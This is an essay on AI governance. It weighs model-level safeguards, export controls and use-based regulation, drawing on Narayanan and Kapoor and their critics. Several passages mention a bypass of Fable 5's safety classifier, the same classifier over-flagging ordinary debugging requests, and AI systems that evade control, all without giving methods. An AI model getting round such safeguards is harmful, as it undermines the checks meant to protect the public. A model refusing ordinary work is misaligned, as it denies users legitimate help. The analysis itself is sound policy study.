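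Anthropic has since proposed grading bypasses by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily they can be turned into an attack, and how easily others could find them. Based on Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion. The proposal is unfinished, and Amazon and other companies that would be judged by it are drafting it. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, doubts that any technical fix will last. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he concedes that uncontrolled access to AI is dangerous, but he thinks strict controls push buyers towards foreign alternatives and sees no clearly better choice.

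In September, Anthropic released the next versions on the terms it had chosen in June. Axios reported that it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

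## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Anthropic's filters and the Commerce Department's order both tried to prevent dangerous help by restricting the model itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think society should put most of its defenses elsewhere. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and defended it in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Much of the reply applies directly to the Commerce Department's order, which came a month later, in June.

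### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology. They put electricity and the internet in the same category, so a normal technology can still transform a society. They describe current AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommend that people treat it as one. They argue against the expectation of superintelligence, an autonomous system so much more capable than people that keeping control of it becomes the central problem.

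"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will transform society gradually, because putting a method to use takes longer than inventing it. Researchers can improve a language model in months, but companies then have to build products from it, and people have to change their habits, their workplaces and sometimes their laws to use those products well. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little for measured productivity. The gains came once factory owners had rearranged their buildings around production lines. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a medical software company, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition.

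*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reduces the thesis to the causal claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, which leaves many places to intervene in between. It says that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and it accepts that AI's abilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely. It calls its forecast a median outcome and declines to guess what follows. The 2025 essay leaves out military AI, on the ground that its classified capabilities need a separate analysis. That omission matters for the June order, since Lutnick's stated fear was that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models.

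Some sympathetic readers would still drop the word "normal". A writer in Prospect worries that it implies machines that behave in ways people already understand, and cites a day-long malfunction of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, as a counterexample. A regulator can accept the whole argument about slow adoption and still find it hard to write safety tests for a product whose behavior is poorly understood.

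### The context a model lacks

A phishing email impersonates someone trustworthy to steal a password. To break into a large company's systems, an attacker might scan social media for employees who have posted personal details, pick a target, write a personalised phishing email, and log in with the stolen password. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model can help with several of these steps without doing anything that looks malicious. Marketing departments also search public profiles and write persuasive personalised emails. The harm comes from the way the attacker combines the steps, and that plan is in the attacker's own software, which the model can't access.

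"AI as Normal Technology" argues that controls on a model will either be too restrictive or fail against anyone who can combine harmless-looking outputs. If a developer trains the model to refuse to write persuasive emails, marketers can't use it to write them. If the developer allows such emails, attackers can get them too. The paper compares trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

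"AI as Normal Technology" rejects, on security grounds, the idea of giving a model more context to judge intent, for instance by letting it read the user's files and search history. Security engineers try to give each program only the access its task requires, and a chatbot that holds everyone's private data would be a tempting target for hackers.

Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 fits the argument well. The request looked like one a defender would send, and the classifier that blocked it also flagged more ordinary debugging, so both sides of the dilemma appeared within three weeks.

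But phishing is nearly the ideal case for the argument, because a harmful email and an innocent one can be identical. Other requests contain more context. Few people need step-by-step help in making a flu virus spread more easily, so a developer who refuses that request loses few legitimate users. The dilemma also depends on effectiveness being all or nothing. The benefits of the safeguard in the earlier worked example clearly outweighed its drawbacks, even though it was only partly effective. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this, saying that training a model to refuse can slow down casual attackers. A developer can also have information that the model lacks. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic knew who its customers were, whatever any one request looked like.

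The argument therefore shows that a model-level safeguard will let some harmful requests through, especially when they look like useful ones, but not that such a safeguard is worthless.

"AI as Normal Technology" proposes putting the main defences against phishing where the attack arrives. Email services filter suspicious messages, browsers warn about fraudulent sites, operating systems block unauthorised access, and companies train their staff. These defences were developed against human attackers and work regardless of who or what wrote the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent defences are controls on the purchase of materials and the screening of orders.

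### Four ways to govern a new technology

Putting defences there is an example of resilience, a concept Narayanan and Kapoor take from *Resilience*, by the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017). Marchant and Stevens classify ways of governing an emerging technology by whether they take effect before or after harm occurs, and whether they lean towards permitting or prohibiting the technology.

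| Approach | Takes effect | Leans towards | Example in Marchant and Stevens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Before harm | Permitting | A new chemical | Needs data that new technologies lack |
| Precaution | Before harm | Prohibiting | Modifying a flu virus to make it more contagious | Usually overlooks the harm of going without the technology |
| Liability | After harm | Prohibiting | A self-driving car accident | Victims may be unable to prove the cause, or the company may be unable to pay |
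| Resilience | After harm, with preparation beforehand | Permitting | Artificial intelligence | Cannot repair irreversible harm |

Regulators use risk analysis to set pesticide limits. It works for many chemicals because toxicologists can test them in advance and chemicals with similar structures tend to behave alike. Marchant and Stevens use "precaution" to mean something close to the strong form of the precautionary principle.

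Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it. It never suppresses a product that turns out to be harmless, and the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful. Marchant and Stevens illustrate its limits with the example of a person whose lungs are damaged by carbon nanotubes. Dozens of firms may use the material, so the victim can't tell whose product was responsible. Too few studies exist to prove causation in court, and the firm may have closed by the time the illness appears. Someone who loses money to a phishing email would similarly struggle to work out which model, if any, wrote it.

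A resilient electricity network limits how many homes lose power in a storm and restores it quickly. Some resilience measures are procedures, such as monitoring a product after approval or giving a rule an expiry date. Others are physical or technical, such as stockpiles, backup systems and kill switches. Narayanan and Kapoor widen the idea slightly to include making harm less likely after a shock, such as the theft of a model's weights or a sudden improvement in attackers' abilities.

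Narayanan and Kapoor choose resilience for AI mainly because they think nobody can work out the risks before people use the technology. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. AI catastrophe has no comparable record and no agreed model, so forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. In the earlier worked example, the best restriction depended on the yearly probability of catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that no official can know which probability to use.

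Many resilience measures, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, better-trained regulators and research on risks, would also help whether AI remains an ordinary tool or becomes superintelligent. But "AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that spreading powerful models widely and promoting competition among developers would make a superintelligent system harder to contain. The paper recommends pursuing those policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

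Marchant and Stevens support this case less firmly than the table suggests. They say the argument for acting in advance is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible, and they put the engineering of flu viruses under precaution for that reason. When they assigned AI to resilience in 2017, they were thinking of the danger from a distant superintelligence. A model that could help someone engineer a flu virus belongs partly under precaution and partly under resilience. They also say society can rely less on precaution if strong resilience measures can be put in place, so much of the argument about AI depends on whether anyone is building those measures.

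### Nonproliferation and the single point of failure

Nonproliferation means limiting how many actors can obtain a powerful capability, through measures such as export controls, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on publishing weights. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could enforce such limits for long. Many organisations already share their code, data and training methods, and a state can easily afford to train a model. In their 2026 reply they contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium. Even with that physical constraint, nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force.

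*AI as Normal Technology* also argues that restricting who can build frontier models would be fragile even if it worked. If only a few companies can build them, thousands of products will depend on the same few models, and one flaw will expose them all. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely by targeting Microsoft Windows because so many machines ran it. A strategy that relies on keeping a capability scarce also fails all at once if somebody steals the weights or researchers find a much cheaper way to train. In slides for a talk with the same title as the paper, Narayanan says that restricting access makes the eventual shock more sudden. Defenses such as email filters and disease surveillance fail more gradually, and one can fail without the others failing.

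Restricting AI models can also weaken defenders. Long before language models, programmers had tools that found software flaws at a scale no person could match. These tools were free to anyone and became central to defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than outsiders do. "AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that earlier changes of this kind did not go smoothly. When worms and similar attacks were new, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and the paper suggests that earlier government help with security might have reduced the damage.

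The single-point-of-failure argument is sound against a government that relies on nonproliferation alone. A government that restricts a model and also hardens its hospitals still has one defence if the other fails. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the restriction draws attention away from other defences. This may happen, but they give little evidence for it, and they explain governments' neglect of resilience differently. They say resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the American federal government is bad at, while the executive branch can act against a company on its own. Governments were underinvesting in pandemic prevention well before anyone proposed to license AI models.

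### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Thompson wrote that AI may justify extraordinary regulations but did not define the term, so Narayanan and Kapoor define it. They treat it as a matter of degree, and three features make a regulation more extraordinary.

- The intervention is precautionary. It restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate, without evidence that the harm has occurred. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive remedy would deal with the danger.
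- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse, along with that company's other customers.
- It bypasses the usual processes of government and relies on one-sided authority such as an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention with one of these features may still be right, but each additional one raises the standard of justification it has to meet.

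The order of 12 June clearly has the first two features. Lutnick acted on a fear of diversion, and he restricted a company and its customers though nobody had accused them of helping foreign spies. The third is less clear. Commerce acted under an existing statute and could claim to have followed its normal process, but the short notice and the novel use of the statute were hardly routine. The voluntary pre-release scheme would score low on all three. The authors say much the same of the voluntary testing plan that was rumoured when they wrote.

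The second mark is the most open to dispute. Sellers of explosives are not directly responsible for bombings either, yet few people think it extraordinary to require them to have a license. The burden on an innocent seller matters most when nearly all the buyers are innocent too, so how much weight this mark deserves depends on how widely useful the product is.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on legitimacy, holding that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Many people reasonably reject the belief that AI may soon become uncontrollable. Narayanan and Kapoor say some scholars with no money at stake opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024 because its justification rested on premises they didn't share. Paying for vaccines or software repairs doesn't restrict anyone's freedom in the same way, so it needs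 less agreement.

Taken strictly, the principle would rule out many ordinary precautions, such as the restrictions governments placed on ozone-depleting chemicals while some reasonable people still disputed the science. It also leaves out the people exposed to the danger, who might reasonably reject the belief that everything will be fine. Sunstein criticizes the strong precautionary principle for counting the risks of only one option, and the same criticism applies here in reverse. The argument works better as a reason to prefer the less restrictive of two measures that would protect people about equally well, which is close to the European Commission's test of proportionality.

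They also warn that if a government wants to keep dangerous abilities scarce while those abilities keep spreading, it will have to control published weights, then access over the internet, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask advocates of intervention to say in advance where they would stop. American history gives them some support, since court rulings and executive action rolled back the government's 1990s controls on encryption software. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any description of bomb-making on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime, so in that case legislators narrowed a broad restriction rather than escalating. They also mention the FBI's surveillance powers, which grew after terrorists took up dynamite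 and which the public accepted.

### Restrictions they would accept

Narayanan and Kapoor still want AI companies to be regulated. They would require transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They want regulators to control uses where mistakes have serious consequences, as they do with medical devices. In the reply, they call American export controls on advanced chips a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree.

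They also accept that delay is sometimes useful. Testing a model before release could give defenders time to prepare, and limiting access to an advanced model might help in the short run. They call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies lack the staff to use what it finds. They expect rivals and open-weight models to catch up within months, so they judge a restriction largely by what people do while it lasts.

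People who see AI as a normal technology are closer to their opponents than the slogan implies. Anthropic's decision in April to give Mythos Preview to defenders first restricted a whole model, and they can support that for a few months. They would object if a government kept extending the restriction while the hospitals remained unprotected. The June order does badly by this standard because it also cut defenders off from Mythos 5 for two weeks.

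### Surprises, and attackers who move first

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, calls the original essay one of the best pieces of writing on AI. He agrees that the economy so far looks as it would with an ordinary new technology. Unemployment in the United States is below 5%, and employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whom many people expected AI to replace. He disagrees with the essay about the dangers. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, he thinks AI is abnormal because its abilities are emergent, meaning that they appear during training without anyone planning them, and even the developers may not know about them. He suggests that a government facing such hazards may have to stop companies from selling some products.

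Anthropic's test on viral shells supports Thompson's view, because the company had not explicitly trained its models for the task. Carmakers don't discover unrelated abilities in their cars after production. The reply to Thompson says little about emergence and instead argues that tools that outperform people at finding software flaws are nothing new, and that society absorbed them. This is a reasonable answer for software, but it doesn't address abilities in a field where no such tools have circulated and defenders have had no practice.

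The 2025 guide has a better answer. Because people can't foresee how AI will affect society, institutions should build resilience, so that they can respond quickly whatever happens, and should not count on predicting and preventing each harm. This answer holds as long as society can survive the surprise and has time to react. Thompson's worry is about cases where one of those conditions fails.

Attackers pose a more awkward problem. The original thesis is reassuring because it holds that organisations take years to absorb a new technology, but a criminal gang doesn't have to retrain a workforce, satisfy a regulator or redesign a factory. The reply concedes this, and says that the thesis's view of misuse never depended on slow adoption, but on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more and how much society invests in defence.

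The concession weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument more than they acknowledge. When someone finds a flaw in widely used software, the maker has to write a repair, and every hospital and water company that runs the software has to install it. An attacker needs to reach only one that hasn't. Defence therefore depends on adoption, with all the delays that the 2025 essay describes, while attack mostly doesn't. The same slowness that protects workers from sudden unemployment leaves hospitals open to attack. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this weakness, since they want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and payments to experts who find flaws in products beyond those of tech companies. They also say that these measures won't happen without investment and planning.

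### Critics who call AI abnormal

Other critics dispute the comparison with electricity. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that institutions may absorb AI slowly but says this is a fact about institutions rather than AI, and that a slow change can still be unprecedented. On this view, earlier general-purpose technologies helped people act on the world with their own minds, whereas AI can stand in for the mind. It also follows that people who argue from past continuity could never recognise a real break, since they would dismiss every one because earlier predictions of a break were wrong.

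The criticism succeeds against "normal" as a description of AI but does less damage to the policy, and oliviahelens grants that the conclusions about resilience and decentralisation can hold without the thesis. Some of the thesis is also testable. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. Oliviahelens cites work by the Forecasting Research Institute in which language models had passed the median member of the public and were on course to match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. If that happens, it will seriously weaken the prediction, although skill at forecasting elections does not by itself give anyone control of infrastructure such as a power grid.

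Evidence from software engineering partly supports the view of AI as a normal technology. AI now writes most of the code at some companies, sooner than the 2025 essay led readers to expect. In an interview with Persuasion, Narayanan says that employment of software engineers is still growing because people still decide what to build and are responsible for the result. He splits the work roughly into thirds (deciding, writing and delivering) and thinks AI has shortened only the writing. This supports the claim about jobs but has little bearing on misuse, since an attacker isn't accountable to a customer for the quality of the work.

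Critics also object that the essay treats catastrophe mainly as AI escaping control, a danger it considers speculative. Biological weapons are a more concrete danger, and a model could contribute to it without acting autonomously, by helping a person build them.

### What the biology evidence can settle

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the risk of biological weapons real, but they argue that it is no more an AI risk than an internet risk because so much of the information is already online. Like Wang and colleagues, they stress that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. In the reply, they propose strengthening those barriers by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would also work against attackers who don't use chatbots.

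The best direct test of the claim about skill is a randomised trial that compared 153 novices doing laboratory work with and without help from mid-2025 AI models. It found no significant difference on its main endpoint, as believers in practical barriers would expect. This is stronger evidence than a written test, because a model can score well on virology questions without improving anyone's laboratory skills.

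This result can't rule out a moderate effect. If a model raised novices' success rate from 5% unaided to 10%, a trial with about 75 people in each group would fail to detect the difference roughly four times out of five. The models tested were also about a year older than Mythos 5, and no published laboratory trial of novices appears to have used models from 2026.

Anthropic's statement of June 2026 concerns different people. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which reports its safety tests, the company says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. The statement is a developer's assessment, not a trial, and Anthropic has an interest in appearing both capable and careful. But a company gains little commercially by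 announcing that its product could help a weapons programme.

The trial and the statement are compatible because a novice lacks the hands-on skill that a model can't easily supply, while a well-resourced group already has laboratories and trained staff and may lack the expert advice that a model gives. Screening DNA orders does much less against a group that can make its own DNA. Against such a group, the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor favour are mostly limited to detecting an outbreak and treating people afterwards. They accuse governments of massively underspending on both.

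Restricting the model may not stop that group either. A state backer could steal the weights or eventually train its own model, as they say of nonproliferation generally. A restriction would be most effective against a group in between, with a working laboratory but no means of building a frontier model. The trial didn't study such people, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there are.

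## The case for regulating uses instead of models

Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to control uses of AI in which mistakes have serious consequences. Other writers go further and say the law should regulate what people do with AI and leave companies and researchers free to build and publish models. They made much of their case in 2024 while opposing SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required developers of very large models to assess them for dangerous abilities before release and keep the means to shut them down.

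### Who makes the case

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that policy "should focus on how AI is used, not how AI is built." If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't regulate how hammers are made. American lawmakers likewise put no special duties on the protocols that carry web pages and email, and held the people who built on them accountable.

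His firm invests in start-ups, and he argues openly on their behalf that they can't assign dozens of lawyers to a complicated law, as a large company can. Jeremy Howard, who attacked the bill in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), runs the AI laboratory Answer.AI and writes widely used open-source software for training models. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who made a similar case in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), teaches AI through his company DeepLearning.AI and runs a fund that starts AI companies. All three have interests that the rules they oppose could harm.

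People with less at stake have reached similar conclusions. In *The US Must Prioritize Use-Case AI Regulation* (2023), Kadija Diallo, a researcher on technology and human rights, argued for building on existing agencies. Wang and colleagues also prefer rules on uses, though one of the four works at Microsoft Research.

The investors' position is also less absolute than the slogan. a16z's *A roadmap for federal AI legislation* starts with punishing harmful uses, but also calls for protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks and for a national standard of model transparency. In *Setting the agenda for global AI leadership*, the firm asks Congress to take responsibility for laws on the design and performance of models, because a patchwork of state laws could cripple small companies. Part of the firm's objection is therefore to states writing the rules on models.

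### Motors, blenders and bombs

Ng compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers had to pay for every harm that anyone did with a motor, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. There might be fewer bombs, but there would also be no dialysis machines. An inspector also cannot tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. Ng wants regulators to examine the blender and to ban some kinds of munition outright.

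The comparison with motors works best for open-weight models, because their developers, like motor makers, lose control of the product once they release it. A company that hosts its own model can still control who uses it. Ng points out that people also get round the refusals of hosted models, but a safeguard that stops most dangerous users can still be worth having.

Howard and Ng are right that a developer can't foresee every misuse, but it can foresee some kinds. Anthropic, for example, tested Fable 5's safeguards against hacking before releasing the model. Wang and colleagues explain that courts usually hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen, so telephone makers aren't liable for crimes that callers plan. They still wouldn't exempt model developers, because a few companies control the components on which everyone else builds.

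### Punishing the wrongdoer

Perault also argues that most of the necessary law already exists. Statutes on fraud, civil rights and unfair trade practices contain no exception for AI. Prosecutors may need technical training, and agencies may need to share information, but neither requires a law about models. Diallo's example is the decades-old Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that, under the act, their algorithms must not discriminate and they must give applicants detailed reasons for a refusal.

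Fake product reviews show why a rule on use can be more precise than a filter. In *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*, Ng doubts that a model could distinguish a real customer who wants help writing a review from a spammer who wants a fake one. As with phishing emails, the text may be the same in both cases. The Federal Trade Commission, which has banned fake reviews, can act against the spammer without restricting the model.

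Regulating uses works well against a lender, which has an address, a licence and money to pay a fine. It works less well against a ransomware gang in another country, and a prosecution after a pandemic comes too late for the victims. Howard concedes that the law can define what is illegal but can't control what people do.

Ng's other example is more contested. He praises the DEFIANCE Act, a US bill that would impose civil penalties on people who make and distribute sexual deepfakes of others without consent, whatever software they use. Wang and colleagues think the same harm may be an exception to their preference for regulating uses, because abusers can make such images cheaply, immediately and in large numbers, and victims struggle to get them removed. They suggest that lawmakers might require image generators to include a filter, though they acknowledge that existing filters have only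 partly worked. Both sides accept that abusers can evade filters, but they disagree about whether punishment alone is fast enough.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Howard's longer paper, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), distinguishes releasing a model from deploying it. Release means giving other people the weights and code, while deployment means connecting the model to inputs and outputs so that it can have an effect, whether in a public chatbot or inside the developer's own company. Howard would regulate deployment but not release, since the weights have no effect until somebody runs the model.

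Howard uses Qwen 2, a Chinese model, to show how easily others can change a published model. It gave the Communist Party's line on Taiwan and the detention of Uyghurs until other developers trained it further, for about 0.03% of the time spent on the original, and produced a model that contradicted those answers. Under a proposed change to SB 1047, as Howard describes it, the original developer would have stayed responsible for a modified model unless the new training used more than 25% of the original computing. He concludes that requiring developers to show a model is safe before publishing it would amount to a ban, because nobody can guarantee what others will do with it later.

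The same facts also support the opposite policy. Training that removes propaganda from a model can also remove its refusal to discuss pathogens, and because nobody can recall the copies, no restriction could work after publication. Howard's premises show that the choice is close to all or nothing, but not which option is better.

His alternative has a gap as well. He would apply SB 1047's duties to deployed systems whose models together exceed a computing threshold. ChatGPT is a deployed system, and people use it for almost everything, so a rule on the whole of ChatGPT is nearly as broad as a rule on the model inside it. A rule becomes narrow only when it attaches to something like drug dosing or tenant screening. (After publishing the paper, Howard learned from a California legislative committee that the bill's definition had been meant to cover systems all along.)

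American speech law may give people who publish weights a further defence. Howard compares models to the printing press and the internet, and cites *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), in which the Supreme Court found that a law on online content violated the First Amendment because it was too broad and vague. A developer could argue that a law against publishing weights also restricts publication, and could cite the court rulings that helped end the 1990s controls on encryption software. It is uncertain how far this argument would succeed. Howard insists that weights are only numbers, which makes them look more like a machine part than a pamphlet. Even if a court treated weights as speech, the government could defend a narrow restriction by pointing to a grave danger.

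### One assistant in four tiers

Supporters of use-based rules usually want stricter duties for riskier uses, as in the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The illustrative scheme below combines safeguards that Howard recommends for deployed systems, such as testing, human oversight and appeals, with the outright bans Ng supports. Every row describes the same assistant running on the same model.

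| Tier | What someone does with the assistant | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A patient drafts a letter asking her employer for time off | Nothing beyond general law |
| Advisory | She asks whether she can take ibuprofen with warfarin | The provider warns her that the answer may be wrong and tells her to ask a pharmacist |
| High-risk | Her clinic uses the model to recommend warfarin doses | The clinic tests it on its own patients' records, a doctor approves each dose, and patients can challenge a decision |
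| Prohibited | A fraudster forges prescriptions | Criminal penalties |

If the dosing tool fails its tests, the clinic has to stop using it, but the patient can still use the same model to write letters. The June order against Fable 5 could not separate those uses. The clinic should also bear the duty because it has the patients' records, employs the doctors and chose to use the tool.

The scheme is worse at separating the first two rows. The patient may go from her letter to her question about ibuprofen within one conversation, without any organisation having decided to use the model for medicine. Only the provider can notice the change, by having software read what she types. Anthropic's classifiers already work this way for biology and hacking. In practice, a duty in the advisory tier therefore applies to the general assistant, and it brings some of the false alarms that use-based rules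 are supposed to avoid. The forger is even harder to place in a tier because he won't disclose what he is using the model for.

Use-based rules therefore work best when an organisation stands between the model and the person it might harm. They are weakest when a malicious user works with the model directly, which is the usual scenario in concerns about biological weapons and hacking.

### Which older tools still work

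Lenders, landlords and employers used AI before chatbots existed, and regulators developed ways of checking it. Wang and colleagues ask which of these methods still work for general-purpose models. For example, a lender can train a system to predict whether borrowers will repay using some of its past loans, then compare the system's predictions for the remaining loans with what those borrowers did. The test has a clear target and covers the kind of case the system will be used on, and another auditor can repeat it.

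A general-purpose model on its own has no specific use to test, so evaluators give it sets of questions, often multiple choice, that may have little to do with anyone's real work. A different prompt or a little extra training can also change how it performs. Wang and colleagues therefore think that SB 1047's pre-release assessments would have been the wrong place to look for harm.

The objection to regulating models is stronger for fairness than for dangerous abilities. Nobody can tell whether a model discriminates against borrowers until a lender uses it to make loans. But if no prompt that experts try gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen, that is useful evidence about every product built on it, although later training might add the ability.

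Much of the old toolkit becomes usable again once a company puts the model to one purpose.

| Tool | General-purpose model on its own | The same model in a lender's software |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test against known outcomes | No single outcome to test against | Works, until someone changes the model or the prompts |
| Check for discrimination | Says little about any real decision | Works on the lender's actual decisions |
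| Disclosure of data sources and the factors behind a decision | Means little for a model trained on billions of pieces of data | The lender can describe its own data but not the developer's |
| Liability for foreseeable harm | The developer can't foresee most uses | The lender knows the use, but courts may struggle to separate its changes from the original model |

The problem in the third row has already come up. Wang and colleagues cite a New Mexico bill that defines AI broadly enough to include systems that generate content, but requires disclosures that make sense only for a system with identifiable datasets. The problem in the last row is likely to be expensive. Product law can treat a supplier's part separately from the finished machine, but a company that does further training on a model changes the part itself.

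For biological weapons, Wang and colleagues recommend tracing the steps from a person's intention to an idea, a genome sequence, a living organism and its release. At each step, regulators should ask what stops people now and whether AI weakens it. Controls on dangerous materials may still work even if a model supplies the knowledge to make a weapon. They would be much less effective if a model provided a way to make one from uncontrolled materials. So the effectiveness of rules on these later steps still depends on what the model can do.

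### Duties that begin with a high-risk use

EU governments were proposing to make developers of general-purpose models manage risks and document their data. In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (2022), Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, argued that good design can't guarantee that a model will be fair or accurate in thousands of later applications. He also objected that the proposal would cover a model that somebody had adapted to recommend clothes.

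He would start the duties when a company wants to sell a model for hiring, medicine, education, finance or another high-risk use. The developer would then have to hand over the model, with documents on its data and training. A company building a hiring tool, for example, could test the model without limit, remove parts of it and change the rest. It would also take full responsibility for the result, so regulators would have one company to deal with.

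This solves a real problem, because a hospital supplier can't properly inspect a model that it can only send requests to over the internet. But it is hard to apply to a frontier model in 2026. Sending the weights of something like Mythos 5 to every company that builds medical software would give thieves many more places to steal them, and few of those companies could run the model. Engler admits that his proposal does nothing about what he calls proliferation harms, such as deepfakes and harassment by people outside any business relationship, and probably makes them slightly worse. He thinks no rule on models could prevent them either. That is close to true for published weights but too strong for hosted models, whose developers can at least filter requests.

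A milder version would transfer duties to the buyer but let the developer keep the model's weights. Under the EU AI Act, as Wang and colleagues note, a company that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose takes on the legal duties of a provider. A regulator could add a right to detailed testing by an independent laboratory, so that the buyer gets evidence about the model.

### Which kind of rule reaches more people

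Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that regulating uses often has a far broader scope than regulating the technology, though it sounds more modest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that officials who police uses must check everyone's use of everything, whereas under a rule on the technology, everyone else is free once the laboratory complies.

In *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a post on his site Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball favours rules on conduct, such as a ban on fraud that applies whatever tool the fraudster uses. He distinguishes these from the multiplying rules about AI in classrooms, police departments and household appliances, which he opposes. When OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, its 2024 voice assistant, a researcher pointed a phone camera at his own face and the model guessed his mood. The EU AI Act bans using AI to infer people's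 emotions at work or school, except for medical and safety reasons. Ball asks whether ChatGPT had just become illegal in European schools, and why software shouldn't do what any teacher may do by looking at a face.

The wording he quotes offers a partial answer. It covers using such a system, or putting it into service, "for this specific purpose", so a school could arguably keep ChatGPT as long as nobody used it to read pupils' moods, though the school now has to worry about one more thing that a general assistant can do. A rule on conduct would also have to distinguish a teacher's glance from a camera that records every child's mood all day.

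A reader who appears to be Hammond replied that Ball had proved his point about the EU. He wrote that rules on conduct were better, but still broader than using computing thresholds to select a few laboratories for oversight. Ball had accepted such a threshold for reporting duties. But fraud law already binds everyone, so applying it to AI adds little new burden despite its breadth.

There is some evidence from American states that the broader rules multiply. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association lobbies against such laws, and its total includes AI bills of every kind. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

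The cost of a rule depends on more than the number of people it covers. Suppose ten developers each spend $5 million a year on tests and reports, while 50,000 clinics, lenders and employers each spend $4,000 a year assessing their uses of AI (these figures are invented). The rule on models costs $50 million a year and the rule on uses costs $200 million. But if the rule on models also delays a release that would have been worth $10 a month to each of ten million people, every month of delay adds $100 million to its cost. After a six-week delay, the two rules cost the same. Hammond's objection is therefore strong if the alternative is a reporting duty, but weak if the alternative is withholding the model. The two rules also prevent different harms, since a developer's tests for pathogen risks won't catch a clinic's dosing errors.

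Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, also argues in *AI Is Not A Product* that rules for individual products leave governments no room to weigh the benefits of a model's abilities against their dangers, as they have to do. Anti-scam campaigners will ask for one restriction and trade unions for another, and few people will lobby for the benefits lost as a result. Medicines regulators do weigh benefits against harms, which suggests that Leicht overstates the problem within a single field. He has a point across fields, because a bank regulator has no reason to consider how a restriction affects schoolchildren.

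He also predicts that burdensome rules will provoke a backlash that removes useful protections too. R Street Institute's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation* criticizes Colorado's 2024 AI law for imposing compliance procedures on developers, users and others in the supply chain. In May 2026, with lawsuits from Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department pending, the state replaced it with a law based on notices. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC complained that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

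Leicht would move the rules to the inputs of AI, meaning the companies, computing power and models, and accept that some scams and crimes will become easier. Some of his reasons concern autonomous agents and systems that developers use internally, where there may be no product or user for a product rule to cover. The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* likewise lists systems that evade control among the dangers that use-based rules miss, and proposes a central regulator whose requirements increase with a model's abilities.

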